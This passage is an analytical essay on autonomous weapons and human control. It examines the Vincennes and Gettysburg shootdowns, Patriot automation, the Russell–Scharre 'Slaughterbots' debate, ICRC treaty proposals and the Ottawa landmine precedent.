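The Navy's investigation of the 1988 disaster, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, contradicts some retellings in which the Aegis computer identified the airliner as a fighter and shot it down by itself. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

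On the morning of 3 July, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Throughout the seven-minute flight, Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and answering the ship's electronic queries with a code in the mode civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can also use that mode.

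The crew misreported both what the aircraft was and whether it was climbing. A sailor responsible for identification saw a second code, one associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, on a separate indicator. He had selected the airliner but left the indicator's search range on the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and another operator attached that label to the airliner on the ship's large displays. In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, while his console showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on without checking his own console, and later said he had "no reason to doubt them".

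Only the captain, Will Rogers, and his tactical action officer had authority to release weapons, according to a less redacted copy of the U.S. Defense Department's report. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. When an officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. At about 10 miles he turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. The ship had a Phalanx gun in automatic mode that morning, but with "hold fire" on.

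The mistake persisted after the engagement. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missiles struck it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving. Two Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort data to fit what they expect. The captain of USS *Sides*, a frigate 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

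### Why both sides cite the airliner

People who favour more automation can quote Fogarty, who wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the information from his computer system. The general who reviewed the report thought the false account of a descent may have been pivotal, although Crowe doubted that it was decisive. The broader argument is that people under time pressure make fatal mistakes which a machine might avoid. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a former Navy fighter pilot who became a robotics professor, supports this argument with a different accident. In 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, and one investigation counted 130 human errors. The essay argues that armed forces would be obliged to use autonomous weapons if they ever proved better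 than people at identifying targets, but it judges the computer vision of 2019 far too unreliable.

In the airliner case, the officers trusted one another, and the computer's data could have corrected them. Critics of autonomous weapons cite the case as one of misplaced trust in the computer. Peter Singer, the writer whom Human Rights Watch quoted on C-RAM, has argued that nobody on the command crew was willing to challenge it. That account is mostly backwards, although the system's design did contribute to the error. The large displays that the captain watched couldn't show altitude in real time, so he would have had to read it from a smaller screen. But they could show the label "F-14" that an operator had typed in, which made a sailor's guess look like the system's own identification. Fogarty recommended changes to both the altitude display and the indicator that had picked up the stray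 code.

It is also doubtful that a fully automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Its automatic actions depended on the rules people gave it. One rule active that day labelled as hostile only objects above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, which excluded an airliner flying at 380 knots. But the regional command had instructed crews in writing to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". If the crew had programmed that instruction into Aegis and let it fire automatically, the system could have been at least as dangerous as they were.

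### The same mistake in 2024

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. In an investigation published a year later, the Navy faulted the captain's decision to fire, the watch team's failure to challenge him forcefully, and the lack of training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier group. As in 1988, a person decided to fire while relying on a team that had misread the situation. This happened after the Navy had 36 years to learn from the *Vincennes*, so better displays alone seem unlikely to solve the problem.

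The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will face similar problems. Tucker (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the command isn't starting from scratch. Hawley's work suggests that any lessons it draws from Patriot should go beyond the technology. He compares Patriot units unfavourably with nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where crews handle dangerous equipment for years with few accidents because they stay wary and look for small errors. The Army moved its Patriot operators to other jobs before they became proficient. It also tested how well people and the system worked together so late in development that there was rarely time or money to redesign anything. A new command could change both practices, though they come from personnel and procurement rules that apply well beyond Patriot.

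### Erosion or correction

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts use such accidents to argue, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), that decades of added automation in air defences have reduced operators to a minimal role, often without the understanding or the time to question what the system proposes. Because armed forces came to treat this role as normal, they say, it has become a standard for how much human control is enough, although states never openly debated it. On this reading, the long service of Patriot and Aegis is a reason to regulate.

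Defenders of these systems can reply that armed forces found and corrected the faults. After 2003 the Army added oversight to Patriot's chain of command, included incidents like those in Iraq in its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. The same automation also saves lives. Patriot stopped all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended in 2003, and its batteries have protected Kyiv from Russian ballistic missiles since 2023. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, when operators who interfere too much could be as dangerous as those who trust the system too much.

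The corrections were real but incomplete. Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer and that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Yet the Army had at first forbidden Patriot's automatic mode, then came to depend on it, and then lost much of its freedom to use it in 2003, when the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, which Hawley says took Patriot "out of the fight". This history does not fit a steady erosion of control. The *Vincennes* is also an awkward example for Bode and Watts, because its captain had full authority over the weapons and the ship killed almost a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot shootdowns.

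So the third premise is false as a general statement. An armed service made a serious objection when it stopped its own side's missile batteries from firing, and so did an Army laboratory when it called their error rate unacceptable. But neither wanted to scrap Patriot. The Defense Science Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", which is close to what Bode and Watts want. The main difference is whether to leave this to each military or write it into law.

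Only a quite specific law could have prevented these deaths. Requiring a human operator would have changed nothing, because all of these systems had one. Limits on target types, which the Geneva draft recommends, would not have saved the Tornado, because Patriot had classified the aircraft as a permitted type of target. More useful rules would cover how long operators train, what they can see, and whether they have the time and authority to refuse a shot. An outside inspector would find most of that much harder to check than which mode a system is set to.

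## Whether weapons that target people are a different case

According to the argument, a preemptive ban misframes the issue because states already own and accept autonomous weapons. That doesn't follow if the ban covers only weapons that differ from Phalanx and Patriot in some way that matters. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who testified to the Lords, has argued for such a ban for more than a decade. He gives two reasons, often without separating them. The first is that the weapons he wants to ban attack people, while missile defences attack objects. The second is that a few people can launch a million weapons if the weapons need no operator. These reasons apply to different sets of weapons, so it helps to test them separately.

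### What the weapon attacks

Russell's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) set missile defences aside as "autonomous but not lethal" because they target missiles. This description fits Phalanx in its main role, but not Patriot or Aegis, which can also engage crewed aircraft. A Patriot that shoots down an enemy bomber has worked as intended and has probably killed the crew. The officers of the *Vincennes* thought they were firing at a fighter, so they expected to kill its crew. Even a weapon permitted to attack only missiles can kill people, as happened when Patriot classified the British Tornado as a missile.

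Harpy is a harder case for Russell. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that engages human targets without supervision, and soon afterwards named Harpy as one of the best-known examples. But Harpy targets radars. If it counts as lethal because its 50-pound warhead would probably kill the radar's crew, then Patriot is lethal too. Russell also said on the podcast that there is no right definition, and that working on one delays the question of what to do about the weapons.

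"Designed to attack people" is a better criterion, because it depends on what the weapon looks for rather than on who dies. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed treaty language that would prohibit any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. Phalanx is triggered by a fast object closing on a ship, Patriot by an aircraft or missile, and Harpy by a radar signal, so the ban wouldn't cover them, but it would cover a quadcopter that searches for human shapes.

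The ICRC would protect a soldier on foot from a machine that would be allowed to kill the same soldier inside a radar van. It draws this distinction, which may seem arbitrary, because a person can stop being a lawful target very quickly. It becomes illegal to attack soldiers once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a weapon launched ten minutes earlier would have to detect the change. A military radar remains a lawful target, and its crew can often get away from it. The ICRC also worries that police forces, which have no use for Patriot, would acquire weapons that target people.

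These arguments concern the risk of unlawful killing, and they support the line better than an argument from dignity does. In *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, Larson (2026) quotes UN secretary-general António Guterres, who calls it "morally repugnant" for a machine to select a target and take a life without human control. That objection applies equally when a Patriot in automatic mode kills a bomber's crew, so anyone who relies on it must either explain why the Patriot is acceptable or call for banning it too.

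The argument from risk has a different weakness, since it depends on how well machines can see. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is "a super strong argument" that AI could reduce civilian deaths, much as guided bombs did, if armed forces want to spare civilians. Russell had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Robots in war* in 2016. He wrote that it assumes armies would use autonomous weapons in the same places and numbers as soldiers, which is like assuming they would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears.

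The Pentagon already distinguishes between people and objects as targets. Its directive lets supervised weapons that defend a ship or base skip a special review by senior officials, but only if they don't select people as targets. Senior officials can still approve weapons that do, so Russell overstated the rule in 2016 when he described it as a prohibition. Still, a government that makes this distinction in its own rules would have difficulty arguing that a treaty couldn't include it.

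### A million at a time

Russell's argument about scale would hold even if autonomous weapons were perfectly accurate. He fears that somebody will send a swarm to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or everyone in one ethnic group, and a machine that recognised its victims reliably would be better at this. He argues that a few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons, whereas a million Kalashnikov rifles need a million soldiers to carry them and practically a whole state to support those soldiers.

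The weapon Russell describes in Issues in Science and Technology is a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, with three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. He says a regular shipping container could hold a million of them. Russell calls this a "speculative scenario", and fitting that many into one container would be difficult. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres and 27 tonnes, which leaves 67 cubic centimetres and 27 grams for each weapon. Toy quadcopters that light exist, but they fly for only a few minutes, and the weapons would also need an explosive charge and a computer able to recognise a person. If each weapon were ten times as big and heavy, though, the attacker would need only ten containers.

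Scharre agrees with much of the mechanism. He told 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones now need about 10,000 people to fly them, whereas with autonomy one person could launch a hundred. Pilots take time to train, but copying software costs almost nothing. He adds that people still have to manufacture, transport and maintain the drones.

Using more weapons also produces more mistakes. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone swarms, pointed out on the Future of Life Institute podcast that even a very small error rate matters with 10,000 drones. With an error rate of one per cent, a hundred of them would attack the wrong target. If the drones share information, one drone's mistake can spread to all the others.

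But the argument doesn't apply to every weapon that targets people. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, Russell says he is "not too worried" about swarms of robotic battle tanks, because a tank costs around $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city. Ship guns and missile batteries are also too big and expensive for the argument to apply. The landmine is the one old weapon that does fit, because armies have laid millions of them and they need no operator, although a mine can't search for its victims.

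### The quarrel over "Slaughterbots"

In 2017, Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which funded it, turned the scenario into a short film, *Slaughterbots*. An arms executive demonstrates a tiny killer quadcopter, and unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. The film premiered at a CCW meeting that November.

A month later Scharre replied in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. In the opening, which appears in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film great propaganda that "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology exists but disputed four assumptions about how people would behave, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that governments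 can't keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and catch small drones, and that chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. He conceded, however, that nothing can keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.

Russell and three colleagues answered him point by point in the same magazine. Russell made his best reply, about mass production, later in Breaking Defense. He agrees that no inspector could find everyone who builds a few killer drones, but building a million requires factories. A treaty would stop companies from producing them openly, and inspectors like those who enforce the chemical weapons ban could look for secret production. Without a treaty, he argues, legal production could make swarms as easy to obtain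 as assault rifles.

In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) responded that he did expect larger and more autonomous attacks by non-state groups, and cited a recent attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He doubted that such attacks would ever reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. In an extract that CNAS (2018) published, he wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible, and that their remaining disagreements came as much from politics and the behaviour of institutions as from science and engineering.

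The war in Ukraine has since partly supported each side. Russia and Ukraine now build millions of small attack drones, so mass production was a safer assumption than Scharre allowed. But they build these drones for the battlefield, and most still need a pilot. Both armies hang nets over supply roads, which is roughly the chicken-wire defence. The nets help, but drones still cause a large share of the casualties.

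### A minimum size

If the danger comes from weapons so small that a container can hold millions of them, a treaty could ban only the small ones. Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed this in late 2019 at the Boston house of Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist. Their compromise would set a minimum weight and a minimum explosive payload for autonomous weapons. The major powers could keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, but nobody would be allowed to make swarms of tiny weapons for killing individuals.

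The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. After an engineer in Russia developed a bullet that burst inside its victim, the country's diplomats feared an arms race and called a conference, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell writes that the ban holds "at least approximately" today. But air forces routinely fire explosive 20 mm shells, which weigh about 100 grams, at aircraft and vehicles. The ban survives mainly as a rule against shooting people with bullets that explode inside the body.

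Russell considers a size limit better than nothing but far from ideal. Adopting one would in effect mean accepting the principle that machines may decide whom to kill. He expects manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit with cheaper and more agile weapons, and a black market would probably emerge. In his view, the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. The exact threshold would also matter a good deal. Turkey's Kargu-2 drone carries about 1.4 kilograms (three pounds) of explosive, so a limit near 400 grams would leave it legal.

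### What drones in service do

People who believe that a machine has already chosen whom to kill usually cite the Kargu-2, a multicopter the size of a dinner plate. Russell says its maker, STM, has advertised autonomous attack and face recognition. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell adds the word "autonomously" when he recounts this.

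The panel was less definite, attributing the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" to lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not describe any attack in which a Kargu-2 chose and killed a person. STM's chief executive later denied that the drone can attack unless an operator presses a button. The denial is hard to reconcile with the drone's advertising, which is itself poor evidence of what happened in Libya.

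In August 2026, Larson reported that, according to experts, nobody had yet verified the use of a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly. An older candidate for such a weapon is the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun near the border with North Korea. Kallenborn describes it as capable of selecting and engaging people, but accounts differ on whether it can fire without a person's approval.

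According to Scharre, people remotely control most drones in Ukraine. Some drones have software that keeps them on course if jamming cuts the pilot's signal, but a drone whose pilot has already picked the target is a homing munition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) finds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. It warns that these limits are loosening.

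Armies have good reasons to loosen the limits on letting weapons choose human targets, because a drone that chooses its own targets needs neither a radio signal nor a pilot. The first attack of this kind could be hard to confirm, since investigators may be unable to tell from the drone's wreck whether a person or a program picked the target. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

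### Where critics and campaigners agree

Jenks accuses the Campaign of moral panic, but he proposes a moratorium on autonomous weapons designed primarily to kill people. So even he thinks governments can single out one kind of autonomous weapon and stop it. His proposal is weaker than the ICRC's, because states can let a moratorium lapse and "primarily" might exempt a drone designed to hunt vehicles that an army could reprogram to hunt people. The ICRC's proposal covers weapons "designed or used" against people.

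In *Army of None*, Scharre discusses several alternatives to a complete ban, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and "rules of the road" to reduce the danger of accidental escalation. He still favoured rules of the road in the 80,000 Hours interview. A ban limited to weapons that target people would allow autonomy where the military argument for it is strongest, in defence against fast attacks. A missile crosses the last 1.5 km to a ship in about five seconds, but a soldier needs several minutes to run that far, which is usually enough time for a person to decide whether to shoot.

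The ICRC's proposal, the most detailed, would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require effective human supervision. Larson writes that Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, stressed to reporters that the ICRC does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute has endorsed the ICRC's call for a binding treaty.

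Most ship guns and missile defences could meet these conditions, but Harpy might not, because nobody supervises it. The ICRC would also allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude buses, for example, because a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon that recognises buses can't detect who is inside. The December 2025 draft in Geneva contained this restriction, but the draft report that governments considered in August 2026 contained neither the restriction nor a ban on targeting people. The views of experts on both sides are now closer to each other than to those of the governments that would have to agree.

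### The landmine precedent

Armies had used anti-personnel mines, which kill people without an operator, for generations before the Ottawa Treaty of 1997 banned them. The treaty defines them as mines designed to be exploded "by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ICRC's proposed rules on autonomous weapons repeat this phrase almost word for word.

The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines. It also permits the Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier sets it off by remote control, but it bans the same mine with a tripwire. The Claymore's legality therefore depends on whether a soldier or the victim triggers it. The argument's second premise is that nobody can draw a line much like this one. The line is unclear for some anti-vehicle mines, because a person can accidentally set off those with sensitive fuses, and the treaty's members disagree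 about whether it covers them. The members have nevertheless destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

The analogy with mines is weaker on the politics. Campaigners against mines could point to thousands of amputees and to a common 1990s estimate that mines killed or injured 26,000 people a year, while campaigners against autonomous weapons have a film and a disputed passage about Libya. The ICRC replies that some of the most effective bans came before a weapon had spread, and cites the 1868 declaration against exploding bullets and the ban on blinding lasers. But armies could do without those weapons fairly easily, and may find it much harder to give up drones that keep working when the enemy jams their signals.

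Major military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, never joined the Ottawa Treaty, and several of them are now among the leading developers of autonomous weapons. In 2024 the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty.

Five states have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. Withdrawals by Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. About 160 states remain members. The five that withdrew wanted the option of using banned mines because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never given up such mines. They did not complain that they couldn't tell a banned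 mine from a legal one.
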